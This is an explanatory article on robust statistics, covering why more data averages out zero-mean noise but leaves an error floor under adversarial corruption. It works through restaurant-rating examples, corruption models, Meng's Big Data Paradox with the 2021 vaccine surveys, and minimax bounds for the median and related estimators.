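# Adversarial bias and zero-mean noise in learning from samples: why more data does not remove corruption-induced error

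## What distinguishes a random error from a chosen one?

Adversarial bias is the error in an estimate that results when somebody chooses the mistakes in the data. Zero-mean noise is random error with an expected value of zero, so readings that are too high tend to offset readings that are too low. Collecting more data, the usual statistical remedy for error, reduces the effect of zero-mean noise at a known rate but can fail completely against chosen errors. A short calculation about averages shows most of the reason.

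The running example is a restaurant-review site that wants to know how much diners like a certain restaurant. Each review is a sample, a word also used for the whole batch of n reviews. The mean, μ, is the average score that the entire population of diners would give. The variance, σ², is the average squared distance of a score from μ, and its square root, the standard deviation σ, is the typical distance. Two reviews are independent if knowing one doesn't help predict the other. An estimator is any rule that turns the reviews into a guess at μ, and the simplest is the empirical mean, the average of the observed scores. Bias is the difference between an estimator's average value over many batches and the true value. Chance may make the estimate too high one month and too low the next, whereas bias shifts it in the same direction every time.

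### Why averaging works on noise

Write an honest review as μ + ηᵢ, where ηᵢ is the noise: this diner's taste, mood and luck with the fish. The error of the average is then (η₁ + … + ηₙ)/n. To find its typical size, square the sum. That produces n terms of the form ηᵢ², each worth σ² on average, and n(n − 1) cross products ηᵢηⱼ, each worth zero on average because the errors are independent and centred on zero. So the squared sum averages nσ², where errors that all pointed the same way would have given something of order n²σ². Dividing by n² gives

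variance of the average = nσ² / n² = σ² / n

and the typical error is σ/√n. Four times the data halves it. If scores run from 0 to 10 and σ is 2, a hundred reviews leave a typical error of 0.2 and four hundred leave 0.1. The general statement that the average closes in on μ as n grows is the law of large numbers. Chebyshev's inequality gives a simple version with a number attached: the chance of missing μ by more than t is at most σ²/(nt²), which goes to zero for any fixed t.

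The calculation needs errors with mean zero, finite variance, and little or no correlation between them. If the errors have mean b instead, the average converges on μ + b. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the cross products no longer vanish, and the variance of the average becomes σ²/n + (1 − 1/n)ρσ², which levels off at ρσ² as reviews accumulate. Correlation that fades between distant samples only slows convergence. If the variance is infinite, the average of independent draws from one distribution with a finite mean still converges on that mean, but the σ/√n rule no longer applies and a single extreme value can distort the average of even a large sample.

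When data arrive in sequence, the errors need not be fully independent, as long as each has mean zero given everything that came before and the variances stay bounded. An earlier error ηₛ is already fixed when ηₜ arrives, so the product ηₛηₜ still averages zero and the cross products drop out as before. The noise over n rounds therefore averages out at the same rate even if the learner chooses what to observe next based on what it has already observed.

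### Noise plus corruption

Corruption is any change to the data that is not part of the random process the learner assumes. Call the change to the i-th sample cᵢ. Then

Xᵢ = μ + ηᵢ + cᵢ

average − μ = (average of the ηᵢ) + (average of the cᵢ)

The same three terms appear in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020). In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and observes only the reward of the option it picked. In this paper, the observed reward is the true value of the chosen option, plus zero-mean noise, plus any corruption the adversary adds. The zero-mean assumption applies only to the noise, and the model's only limit on the corruption is a cap on its total size.

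The decomposition also covers replacement. If a competitor changes a genuine 9 to a 1, then cᵢ is −8. But cᵢ may now depend on ηᵢ, and on all the other reviews too if the competitor has read them.

The average of the ηᵢ shrinks like σ/√n. The average of the cᵢ need not shrink, because an adversary can choose them in ways that each break one of the conditions above.

The most basic difference is that an adversary can choose the sign of each error. If the adversary had to toss a fair coin for the direction of every change, the changes would only add zero-mean noise, which more data would average out. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) gives the example of click fraud, in which bots repeatedly call up a rival's advertisement and never click on it, so that it looks unpopular. Each record is an ordinary non-click, like those honest users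 produce, but the bots' records all push the estimate down, so the errors no longer centre on zero.

The variance limits how much an honest sample typically contributes, while a forged one can take any value the data format accepts. On a ten-point scale, that range is small. Where values are unbounded, the finite-variance condition no longer applies, and a single forged sample can shift the average by any amount. The University of Washington lecture notes *Introduction to robust statistics* (2025) distinguish gross corruption, which alters a fraction of the points without limit, from constrained corruption, which may alter every point but only in restricted ways.

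It also matters when the adversary acts and what it has seen by then. A plain average does not depend on the order of the data, so for a finished batch, timing matters only because an adversary who has seen the data can select which points to corrupt or remove. Suppose the competitor reads all the reviews and deletes the most favourable. Every surviving review is genuine, but each survived because of how it compared with the rest, so the survivors are not independent draws from the population of diners. When data arrive in sequence, an adversary who watches the past and then biases the next observation also violates the weaker condition that each error has mean zero given what came before. Acting early can greatly reduce the amount of corruption needed because, as Lykouris and colleagues observe, standard bandit algorithms base most of their decisions on a short initial phase.

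Corruption need not be malicious. Lykouris and colleagues also mention building work next door that makes a restaurant less pleasant for a while. In *Robust Statistics*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Bahng and Zhang (2026) offer an interpretation with no adversary, in which the statistician has assumed a slightly wrong family of distributions. A method that tolerates the worst corruption of a small fraction of the data also tolerates that mistake, provided the true distribution is close enough to the assumed family. Assuming an adversary is largely a way to require a guarantee that does not depend on guessing how the data went wrong.

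### The corruption models

The mildest standard model is Huber contamination. Each sample comes from the true distribution D with probability 1 − ε and from some other distribution E with probability ε, the corruption fraction. The adversary picks E, knowing D and the learner's method, and cannot intervene after that. The observations are still independent draws from a single distribution, the mixture (1 − ε)D + εE. The law of large numbers therefore still applies (as long as E has a finite mean), but the sample average converges to the mean of the mixture.

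A stronger adversary corrupts a sample that has already been drawn. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) uses a definition in which the adversary reads all n clean samples and then replaces any εn of them with values of its choice. Statisticians call this strong contamination, and learning theorists call it nasty noise. In restricted versions, an additive adversary can only insert points and a subtractive one can only delete them. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) identifies the additive version, with an adversary that has seen the sample, as what security researchers mean by data poisoning. Malicious noise is an intermediate case in which the adversary gets control of each sample with probability ε and chooses its value knowing the earlier samples but not the later ones.

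For sequential problems, counting the total change is often more natural than counting the share of samples changed. Lykouris and colleagues take the largest change the adversary makes to any option's reward in each round, and require the sum over all rounds to stay within a corruption budget C. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* counts only the change to the option actually chosen, and its adversary sees that choice before acting, whereas the adversary of Lykouris and colleagues knows only the probabilities with which the learner will choose. In *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019), the corruption may depend on past choices and on the rewards drawn so far, so C is random and the guarantees depend on its realized value.

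A budget lets the adversary spread small changes over many samples. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt, 2020) covers a related case for ordinary datasets, in which the adversary may move every data point slightly but the average distance moved is limited. The adversary cannot shift the mean by more than that limit.

Each of these models also has variants that differ in what the adversary knows when it chooses its corruption. An oblivious adversary chooses before seeing the random draws, while an adaptive one first sees the data or, in a sequential problem, the learner's past choices. Huber contamination is the oblivious form of the additive model. Canonne and colleagues define a slightly stronger oblivious adversary, which picks the positions and values in advance and may coordinate the values. Terminology varies, and Bahng and Zhang use "Huber contamination"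 for the strong, adaptive model, which most authors treat as separate.

Statisticians studied the problem first. John Tukey surveyed sampling from contaminated distributions in 1960, and in 1964 Peter Huber introduced the mixture model now named after him, along with an optimality result for the median. Frank Hampel developed the theory further in 1971. Computer scientists came to the problem separately. Leslie Valiant proposed malicious noise in 1985, Michael Kearns and Ming Li analysed its limits in 1993, and Nader Bshouty and colleagues defined nasty noise in 2002. Two groups found the first efficient methods for high-dimensional data in 2016, and Lykouris and colleagues brought the budget model to bandits in 2018. By then researchers were also studying the worst-case adversary as a model of attacks on machine-learning training data.

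### Which adversary is stronger?

An adaptive adversary is at least as strong as an oblivious one with the same powers, because it can ignore what it has seen. It can imitate the oblivious adversary by pairing each clean draw with a draw from the distribution that adversary would have used, so that the two differ with probability at most ε, and overwriting the clean draw wherever they differ. The number of overwrites varies, but Bahng and Zhang note that the probability of it exceeding 2εn falls exponentially in εn, so the adaptive adversary needs a corruption fraction larger by at most a constant factor.

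Whether adaptivity makes an adversary more powerful depends on the task. Blanc, Lange and colleagues give a toy example in which the data are fair coin flips and the algorithm answers "yes" if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. In a large sample, an oblivious adversary can hardly change the chance of a "yes", but an adaptive one can count the heads and force either answer by turning over at most fifty coins.

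One defence is to collect a much larger sample, let the adversary corrupt it, and then run the algorithm on a random subset. The adversary can fix the number of heads in the whole sample, but not in a subset drawn at random afterwards. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, prove that this defence works for every algorithm and every type of corruption in their framework. It requires a sample larger by a polynomial factor, with a further logarithmic dependence on the number of values the adversary can change a given point to.

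An adaptive adversary sometimes forces a learner to use more samples than an oblivious one does. Canonne and colleagues show this for testing whether the mean of high-dimensional Gaussian data is zero or at least a given distance from zero. When the dimension is very large, the test needs only about ε times as many samples against an oblivious adversary as against an adaptive one, ignoring logarithmic factors. Estimating the mean, by contrast, takes the same order of samples against either. The gap in testing remains even if the adaptive adversary can only add points, so it comes from the adversary's knowledge of the data rather than an ability to delete points. The paper's evidence suggests that the gap disappears for algorithms that run in reasonable time.

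With infinitely many possible values, the polynomial guarantee can fail entirely. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) construct a family of distributions that a learner can identify with error at most a constant multiple of the corruption fraction when an oblivious adversary adds points. When an adaptive adversary adds them, the learner cannot achieve this however large the sample. They describe the problem as somewhat contrived, and it probably matters more as a limit on the theory than as a practical concern.

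Nasty noise differs from malicious noise in that the adversary also chooses which samples to corrupt. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two for learners that sort examples into two classes. With unlimited computing time, a learner can reduce its error to the order of the corruption fraction under either kind of noise. For efficient algorithms built for one known distribution of inputs, under a standard cryptographic assumption, the tolerable rate of malicious noise can be any chosen number of times higher than that of nasty noise for some problems.

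The same paper contrasts both with random label errors. If every label flips independently with the same probability, below one half, many efficient algorithms can still get arbitrarily close to perfect accuracy. The flips pull the average label towards the middle, so they are not strictly zero-mean, but they never change which label is more common for a given input. If an adversary instead chooses what to corrupt, at the same rate, that rate is essentially a lower bound on the error.

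The ranking of adversaries matters less than one might expect to what more data can do. Zhu and colleagues point out that their oblivious and adaptive models become identical with infinitely many samples, and that the remaining error typically depends on ε and does not vanish.

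## How far can corrupted samples push an average, and does sample size matter?

The error that noise causes in an average shrinks like σ/√n, but the error from corruption depends on how many samples the adversary controls and how far it can move each one.

Suppose the adversary changes εn of the n samples, each by at most M. The changes add up to at most εn × M, and they reach that total when every change has full size and the same sign. Dividing by n gives

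largest shift of the average = (εn × M) / n = εM

If the fraction of corrupted samples stays fixed, sample size does not affect how far an adversary can shift the average. A larger sample contains more honest data, but the adversary can also change proportionally more samples, so the sample size cancels when the total change is averaged. If each sample can be changed by at most 1, an adversary with 5% of the data can shift the average by up to 0.05, whether there are a hundred samples or a hundred million.

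This depends on the signs. Keep the same εn changes of size M, but let a fair coin decide the direction of each. By the same calculation as for honest noise, the squared sum of the changes then averages εnM² and

typical shift with random signs = M√(εn) / n = M√(ε/n)

With 10,000 samples, ε = 0.05 and M = 1, corruption changes 500 samples by 1 each. If all 500 changes point down, the average falls by 0.05. If a fair coin flip sets the direction of each change, the changes typically add up to about 22, up or down, which moves the average by about 0.0022. The ratio of the first shift to the second is √(εn), the square root of the number of corrupted samples, so it grows with the sample size.

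If values are unbounded, an adversary can move the average by any Δ by changing a single sample by nΔ, so a larger sample gives no protection. The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest corrupted fraction that can push it arbitrarily far from the truth. For the average it is 1/n, which goes to zero as the sample grows. This explains why the average "fails horribly" under any corruption, a question the University of Washington notes leave as an exercise. A few extreme values have much less effect on some other estimators, such as the median.

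### Fifty-seven per cent, with growing confidence

Suppose the restaurant-review site now asks only whether a diner would recommend the place, and records 1 for yes and 0 for no. In the whole population of diners the mean is 0.60. A competitor gets into the database and replaces each rating with a 0 with probability 5%, without looking at it first. The average now centres on

0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.57

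so the bias is −0.03. That is less than the maximum of 0.05, because 40% of the ratings the competitor overwrites were zeros already.

Each recorded rating is now a 1 with probability 0.57, so its standard deviation is √(0.57 × 0.43), or about 0.495. The standard error, which is the standard deviation of the average over repeated batches, is 0.495/√n. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average. For large uncorrupted samples, about 95% of such intervals contain the true mean. The table gives the interval for a batch whose average is exactly 0.57, and the approximate chance that a random batch's interval contains 0.60.

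| Ratings | Standard error | 95% interval | Chance of containing 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0495 | 0.473 to 0.667 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 0.00495 | 0.560 to 0.580 | about 1 in 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000495 | 0.569 to 0.571 | practically zero |

With a hundred ratings, the tampering hardly matters because the confidence interval is so wide that it usually contains the true value anyway. With ten thousand, the site would report 57% with a margin of error of one percentage point, but the figure would be off by three points. Collecting a million ratings would produce the same wrong figure with a margin of a tenth of a point.

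The bias equals the standard error when 0.495/√n = 0.03, which gives n ≈ 272. The competitor's bias typically exceeds the random error only above roughly 270 ratings. In general, the crossover comes at (σ/b)² samples, where b is the bias, so halving the bias quadruples the number of samples needed to reach it. Coverage, the share of intervals that contain the truth, falls to about 83% at the crossover and to roughly 50% at 1,000 ratings.

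A competitor who reads the ratings first can shift the average further by overwriting only 1s. Overwriting 5% of the ratings this way reduces the share of 1s from 60% to 55%, so the average centres on 0.55. This shift of 0.05 is the full εM, and it lowers the crossover to just under a hundred ratings.

The same arithmetic looks a little different in terms of squared error. Split the error into the distance between the average and the value it centres on, plus the bias. The first part averages zero and the second is constant, so squaring their sum leaves no cross product on average:

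mean squared error = variance + bias² = 0.245/n + 0.0009

If the competitor doesn't look at the other ratings, squared bias makes up 27% of the mean squared error at a hundred ratings and 97% at ten thousand, because more data reduces only the variance.

An honest sample of m ratings has mean squared error 0.24/m. The effective sample size of a corrupted sample is the number of honest ratings that would give the same mean squared error. It is about 260 for ten thousand corrupted ratings and about 267 for a million. More corrupted ratings can't raise it above about 267, because their average's mean squared error never falls below 0.0009, and 0.24/0.0009 is about 267. The site would get a more accurate average by choosing 300 diners at random and verifying their answers than by collecting another million ratings from the same database.

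### How fast does the total corruption grow?

All of this assumes that the competitor keeps its 5% share as the site grows, but it may still be able to change only 500 ratings when the site has a million. The corruption budget C, the total size of all the changes, is then the better measure. The changes can shift the average by at most C/n, and their importance depends on how large that shift is relative to the noise, which is of order σ/√n.

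| Total corruption | Largest shift | Compared with the noise | Coverage of the usual 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at C | C/n | Vanishes faster | Returns to 95% |
| Grows as a√n | a/√n | Vanishes at the same rate | Settles below 95% |
| Grows as n^(3/4) | 1/n^(1/4) | Vanishes more slowly | Falls to zero |
| Fixed fraction, εMn | εM | Does not vanish | Falls to zero |

The last column assumes that the adversary spends its whole budget in one direction.

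If the number of corrupted ratings is fixed, collecting more data eventually makes the shift they cause smaller than the noise, though this can take a lot of data. Changing 500 ratings from 1 to 0 shifts an average of 10,000 ratings by 0.05 and an average of 100,000 by 0.005. The shift falls to the size of the noise only when the site has about 1.04 million ratings. In general, this happens at (C/σ)² ratings, where C is the number of changes and σ is the standard deviation of a single rating, so doubling the number of changes quadruples the data needed.

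If the budget grows as √n, the errors from corruption and noise shrink at the same rate. The average still converges on the truth, but the interval never becomes reliable. With a equal to σ, for example, the bias is one standard error and coverage is near 83% at every sample size.

In the third row, the average is a consistent estimator because it converges on the truth, but its confidence interval almost certainly excludes the truth once the sample is large. This happens because the interval narrows faster than the bias shrinks. Although collecting more data still improves the estimate, the error bars understate how far off it is.

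Corruption leaves an error floor, an error that remains however many samples arrive, only when it affects a fixed fraction of the samples. The C/n bound applies only to a single average over a finished batch. When a learner chooses what to observe next, a small amount of corruption early on can do lasting harm.

### Honest ratings, biased sample

The same bias can arise without tampering. Suppose every rating on the site is genuine, but satisfied diners are about 12% less likely to post one than dissatisfied diners. The average then centres on 0.57, as it did under attack.

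Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for errors of this kind. Take a population of N people, where person j has the value Yⱼ. Let Rⱼ be 1 if that value ends up in the dataset and 0 if it doesn't. The dataset then holds n values, a fraction f = n/N of the population. The average of the recorded values equals the population average of RⱼYⱼ divided by f. Subtract the population average of Y, and what remains is the covariance of R and Y, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a 0-or-1 variable like R is √(f(1 − f)). So

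sample average − population average = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of Y in the population and ρ is the correlation between having a certain value and being in the dataset. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. The formula is pure algebra and holds for any way of collecting the data, provided the recorded values are accurate. If some of them are false, the average of the corruption terms cᵢ comes on top.

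Under simple random sampling, ρ is a random number centred on zero with a typical size of about 1/√N. This cancels the √N in the second factor, leaving a typical error of about σ/√n when the sample is a small part of the population, which is why pollsters can normally ignore population size. If people's answers influence whether they respond, ρ no longer shrinks as the population grows, so the √N remains and the error is about ρ√N times the standard error of a random sample.

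In a large population, even a tiny correlation between being included in the sample and the value being measured can greatly reduce the accuracy of an average. Meng considers a dataset covering half of the 230 million eligible voters in the United States, with this correlation, ρ, equal to 0.05. The average of those 115 million records would be no more accurate than that of a random sample of 400.

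Size does help in one case, when the dataset covers nearly everybody. The second factor in the formula is 1 when the data include half the population, 0.5 at 80% and 0.1 at 99%, and it reaches zero in a complete census. Short of that, it would be a mistake to read the formula as a promise that the error falls like 1/√n, because ρ usually changes with n too. For a yes-or-no question in which a share p of the population would answer yes, Meng's formulas combine to give

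error = p(1 − p) × (response rate of yes − response rate of no) / f

If a survey sends twice as many invitations and everyone's chance of taking part doubles, the difference in response rates and f both double. The error therefore stays the same, just as εM does when the sample grows.

To find out how large ρ is in practice, Meng compared the results of the 2016 US presidential election with the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, an online survey with 64,600 respondents. He used the roughly 36,000 respondents whom public records confirmed as voters. For Trump's supporters, ρ averaged about −0.005 across the states, which suggests that they were less likely to respond. For Clinton's supporters, it centred near zero.

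Meng guessed that all the polls in the last weeks of the campaign might together have reached 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. With a ρ of −0.005, this pooled sample would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400 voters. Its margin of error would be about five percentage points, but the standard formula would give less than a tenth of a point. The pooled sample is hypothetical, and real polls use weights to correct for groups that respond too rarely. But the effect also appears in the raw survey data. The usual 95% intervals contained Clinton's actual vote share in 26 of 51 contests (the states and Washington DC) and Trump's in only three, all small. For Trump, the misses also grew with the number of voters in the state, at close to the rate Meng's formula predicts for a constant ρ.

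Meng named this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." A comment quoted in the blog post *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) attributes the apparent paradox to error bars that show sampling error instead of total error. That is correct, but an analyst still has to determine how wide the bars should be. Everyone in a sample has responded, so the sample contains no direct information about ρ. Measuring the bias requires an outside benchmark or an assumption about who is missing.

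### Vaccine surveys in 2021

COVID-19 vaccination provided a rare benchmark for surveys because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiled counts of the doses given. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared those counts with estimates from three online surveys of the share of American adults who had received at least one dose. The largest survey, which Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group ran with Facebook, collected about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse collected about 75,000 every two weeks, and the Axios–Ipsos poll collected about 1,000 per wave.

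By mid-May 2021, the Delphi–Facebook survey overestimated vaccine uptake by 17 percentage points, Household Pulse by 14, and Axios–Ipsos by 4.2. The CDC figures used as the benchmark were imperfect because some states reported late. If they were off by 5%, the overestimates would be 14 to 20 points, 11 to 17 and 1 to 7, so the two large surveys would still have larger errors than the smaller Axios–Ipsos survey.

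The standard margin of error for 250,000 responses is about a quarter of a percentage point, even after allowing for the survey's weights. The Delphi–Facebook intervals are too narrow to see on Bradley and colleagues' chart. The Axios–Ipsos intervals were much wider and contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves. In April, the effective size of a weekly Delphi–Facebook sample was below 10.

The error came partly from who answered. The Delphi–Facebook survey drew its sample from active Facebook users, and its weights did not correct for education or race. Even after weighting, the share of adults without a college degree was nearly 20 percentage points lower in the sample than in the population, and these adults were less likely to have had a vaccine. Household Pulse corrected for both education and race, but its estimate of vaccination was still more than ten points too high, so weighting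 on known characteristics wasn't enough to remove the error.

Small surveys can also be inaccurate. Bradley and colleagues looked at three other small or medium-sized online polls, and two of them also missed the benchmark. Axios–Ipsos had recruited more carefully, starting from postal addresses and giving tablets to panel members without internet access. It also worded its vaccination question differently, which may account for some of the gap. A small sample does, however, give a confidence interval wide enough to include the true value despite a moderate bias. Meng calculates that coverage stays above 50% while the bias is less than two standard errors, and is practically zero once the bias exceeds five.

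The designers of the Delphi–Facebook survey accepted that it overestimated vaccination but objected to the tiny effective sample size. Their reply, *Big data, big problems* (Reinhart and Tibshirani, 2021), addressed an earlier version of the paper, which had put the figure at 20. They pointed out that the survey was meant to detect changes over time and differences between places. If a survey overestimates by the same amount in two weeks, subtracting one week's estimate from the other removes the bias. The noise in the difference still shrinks as the sample grows, so a large biased survey can measure a trend well.

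They tested this on the ranking of states by vaccination rate, which a random sample of 20 people couldn't provide. In late March, when the states' rates were similar and therefore hard to rank, matching the survey's ranking would have taken a random sample of nearly 4,000 people. By summer, it would have taken 15,000 to 20,000. These samples are much larger than 20 people but far smaller than the 250,000 responses the survey collected each week.

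The objection is sound for rankings but weaker for trends. Bradley and colleagues found that the survey's error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so the survey also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. The error could have grown even if people's willingness to respond stayed the same. Early in the campaign, eligibility rules largely decided who got a vaccine. Later, individual choice mattered more, and people who chose vaccination may also have been more likely to answer surveys.

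Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, found the same pattern in India. The Facebook survey, with about 25,000 responses a week, was wrong by 37 percentage points on average, compared with 14 for a telephone survey of about 2,700. Their median effective sample sizes were only 2 and 9, respectively. The Facebook survey's effective sample size was larger for estimates of changes over time and, in the American data, for differences between women and men.

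Subtracting one average from another removes a bias only if both averages have the same bias. Survey response habits may change slowly enough for the bias to be roughly the same from one week to the next, but an adversary has no reason to keep its corruption steady. If it knows that the review site compares this month's ratings with last month's, it can leave last month's alone and corrupt a fraction ε of this month's, and the measured change will be wrong by up to εM.

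## Can a better estimator than the average remove the error?

Unlike the average, some estimators limit how far any one data point can move them, which often greatly reduces the error caused by corruption. Under Huber contamination, however, no estimator's worst-case error goes to zero as the sample grows.

### Limiting the influence of a single sample

The median is the middle value once the samples are in order. If an adversary takes a sample that already lies above the median and raises it to a million, the median doesn't change, because the same number of samples still lie above it. The adversary must control about half the samples to push the median arbitrarily far, and this fraction is called its breakdown point. The lecture notes *Short course on robust statistics* (2025) set as an exercise the proof that no estimator has a higher breakdown point if it is translation-invariant, meaning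 that adding a constant to every sample adds the same constant to the estimate.

The trimmed mean discards a fraction α of the samples at each end and averages the rest. Its breakdown point is α, because an adversary who forges more than that fraction of the samples can keep some forged ones in the average.

Median-of-means splits the n samples at random into k equal blocks, averages each block, and takes the median of the k averages. A forged sample can ruin only the average of its own block. The adversary has to ruin about half the blocks to control the result, which takes about k/2 forged samples. The breakdown point is therefore about k/(2n), and a user who expects a corruption fraction ε needs more than 2εn blocks.

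The influence function describes how fast an estimate moves as a small share of the data shifts to some point x. For the average, it is x − μ, which grows without limit as x moves away from the mean μ. For the median of Gaussian data, its magnitude never exceeds about 1.25σ. Forging 5% of the samples therefore moves the median by roughly 0.05 × 1.25σ, or 0.063σ, whether the forged values are ten or ten thousand standard deviations away.

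In exchange for this protection, the median needs about 57% more samples than the average to reach the same precision on clean Gaussian data, because its variance is π/2 times as large. Huber proposed a compromise that treats samples near the centre as the average does and limits the influence of those beyond a cutoff. For 5% contamination, his optimal cutoff is about 1.4σ. He derived it for contamination that is symmetric about the true value, which adds noise but no bias.

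### Two explanations for the same ratings

None of this helps with the restaurant's 1-or-0 ratings. A forged 0 is identical to a genuine 0, so there is no outlier to trim or outweigh.

Suppose the site knows that forgers wrote 5% of its records and finds, after a million ratings, that 57% are 1s. Let p be the share of all diners who would recommend the restaurant, and q the share of 1s among the forged ratings. Then

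0.57 = 0.95p + 0.05q

and q can be anything from 0 to 1. If all the forged ratings are 0s, p is 0.57/0.95 = 0.60. If they are all 1s, p is 0.52/0.95, or about 0.547. Every value in between also fits, with a suitable q.

In the sabotage extreme, p is 0.60 and a competitor forges 0s. In the promotion extreme, p is 0.547 and the restaurant's owner forges 1s. In both cases, the recorded ratings are independent draws that equal 1 with probability 0.57, so any estimator's output has the same distribution in both. The two true values are 0.0526 apart, so any single output must miss at least one of them by 0.0263 or more. Therefore, for any estimator and any number of ratings, the error is at least 0.0263 with probability at least one half in at least one of the two cases.

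The site can still improve on the average. Subtracting 0.025 from the average and dividing by 0.95 gives 0.574, the midpoint of the possible range. This corrected estimate has a worst-case bias of 0.0263 for every p, while the plain average's bias can reach 0.05 for a restaurant that everybody likes. The correction nearly halves the worst-case bias, and no estimator can reduce it further.

The correction requires knowing that 5% of the ratings are forged, and the site can't learn this from the ratings, because a site with no forgeries and a p of 0.57 would also get 57% 1s. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015) point out in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* that the corruption fraction is impossible to estimate if the forged data can follow any distribution. If the site knew from an outside source that 5% of the ratings were forged and that every forged rating was a 0, it could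 divide 0.57 by 0.95 and recover 0.60 exactly.

### The argument for Gaussian data

The same construction works for any two distributions that are close enough in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. On a graph of two density curves, this distance is the area under one curve and above the other. For two sets of 1-or-0 ratings, it is the difference between their shares of 1s.

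Let P₁ and P₂ be two candidates for the true distribution. If the truth is P₁, the adversary adds forged samples wherever P₂ has the higher curve. If the truth is P₂, it adds them wherever P₁ is higher. In both cases, it fills the data up to the upper outline of the two curves. Honest samples make up only 1 − ε of the data, so the gap to fill has area (1 − ε) × TV, where TV is the total variation distance, and the forged samples have a total area of ε. There are enough of them whenever

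TV ≤ ε / (1 − ε)

The adversary draws any leftover forged samples from the same distribution in both cases. The observed data then follow exactly the same distribution whether the truth is P₁ or P₂. With 5% contamination, the limit is 0.0526, the distance between the sabotage and promotion cases.

For two Gaussians with standard deviation σ and means Δ apart, the total variation distance is 2Φ(Δ/2σ) − 1, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x. Setting this equal to ε/(1 − ε) gives

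Δ/2 = σ × Φ⁻¹( 1 / (2(1 − ε)) )

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. At ε = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 0.066σ. Two Gaussians with means 0.13σ apart can therefore produce identical data, and every estimator has a worst-case error of at least 0.066σ.

To do the most harm to the median, the adversary places all its forged samples far out on one side, say the right. The median then settles at the distance b from the true mean where the honest samples to its left make up half the data:

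(1 − ε) × Φ(b/σ) = 1/2, so b = σ × Φ⁻¹( 1 / (2(1 − ε)) )

This is the same expression, so the median's worst-case bias equals the lower bound, and no estimator can have a smaller worst-case bias. The result goes back to Huber's 1964 paper. The *Short course on robust statistics* proves it for translation-invariant estimators and any honest distribution that is symmetric with a single peak. The argument from identical data also covers every other estimator.

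Under strong contamination, the adversary can remove honest samples as well as add forged ones. *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (Peng and Neykov, 2026) shows that two Gaussians then become practically indistinguishable if their total variation distance is at most about 2ε. In the ratings example, an observed share of 57% would be consistent with any true share from 52% to 62%. For Gaussian data, the adversary does the most damage to the median by moving a share ε of the samples from below it to above it, which shifts it by σ × Φ⁻¹(1/2 + ε). This again matches the smallest worst-case error that any estimator can achieve on large samples.

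The table gives the median's worst-case bias on Gaussian data as the sample grows without limit.

| Corruption fraction | Forged samples mixed in at random (Huber) | Adversary reads the sample and overwrites values |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.013σ | 0.025σ |
| 5% | 0.066σ | 0.126σ |
| 10% | 0.140σ | 0.253σ |
| 25% | 0.431σ | 0.674σ |
| 40% | 0.967σ | 1.28σ |
| 49% | 2.06σ | 2.33σ |

A breakdown point of one half guarantees only that the error stays finite. At 40% contamination, the median can still be off by about a standard deviation.

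More data does help to separate candidates that are further apart. Chen and colleagues analyse a test that measures the share of samples in the region where P₁ has the higher curve, then picks the candidate whose predicted share is closer. If the total variation distance (TV) exceeds 2ε, the two error probabilities sum to at most 4 exp(−n(TV − 2ε)²/2). With a distance of 0.2 and 5% contamination, this bound is about 3% at a thousand samples and 0.02% at two thousand. The test doesn't use the value of ε, and Chen and colleagues build general estimators from many such comparisons. An analyst can therefore get a nearly optimal estimate without knowing how much of the data is forged, but needs a value of ε from another source to calculate the estimate's error bar.

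### What the floor depends on

The minimax error is the smallest worst-case error that any estimator can achieve. For Huber contamination, Chen and colleagues bound it from below using the modulus of continuity, ω(ε), which is the greatest distance between the parameters of two candidate distributions whose total variation distance is at most ε/(1 − ε). The minimax error is at least of the order of ω(ε) or the minimax error on clean data, whichever is larger. More samples reduce the clean-data error but do not change ω(ε).

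The size of ω(ε) depends on which distributions the analyst allows. Suppose the analyst assumes only that the honest data have standard deviation σ, and the dataset consists of 90% zeros, 5% values at +4.5σ and 5% at −4.5σ. The true mean is about +0.24σ if the low values are forged and the high ones genuine, or about −0.24σ if the reverse is true. Both explanations involve 5% contamination and an honest standard deviation of σ, so no estimator can guarantee an error below 0.24σ, which is more than three times the Gaussian floor. The Gaussian assumption excludes both explanations because it makes honest values at 4.5σ extremely rare.

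In general, the floor under a finite-variance assumption is of order √ε. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (De Juan and Mazuelas, 2025) compares the floors under several assumptions when the adversary can read and alter the sample. In the table, σ is 1 where the variance is finite. The numbers omit constant factors, so they show only how the floors compare.

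| Assumption about the honest data | Order of the floor | At ε = 0.05 | Reached by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | ε | 0.05 | Median, median-of-means |
| Sub-Gaussian (tails no heavier than a Gaussian's) | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.09 | Trimmed mean |
| Finite variance | √ε | 0.22 | Trimmed mean, median-of-means |
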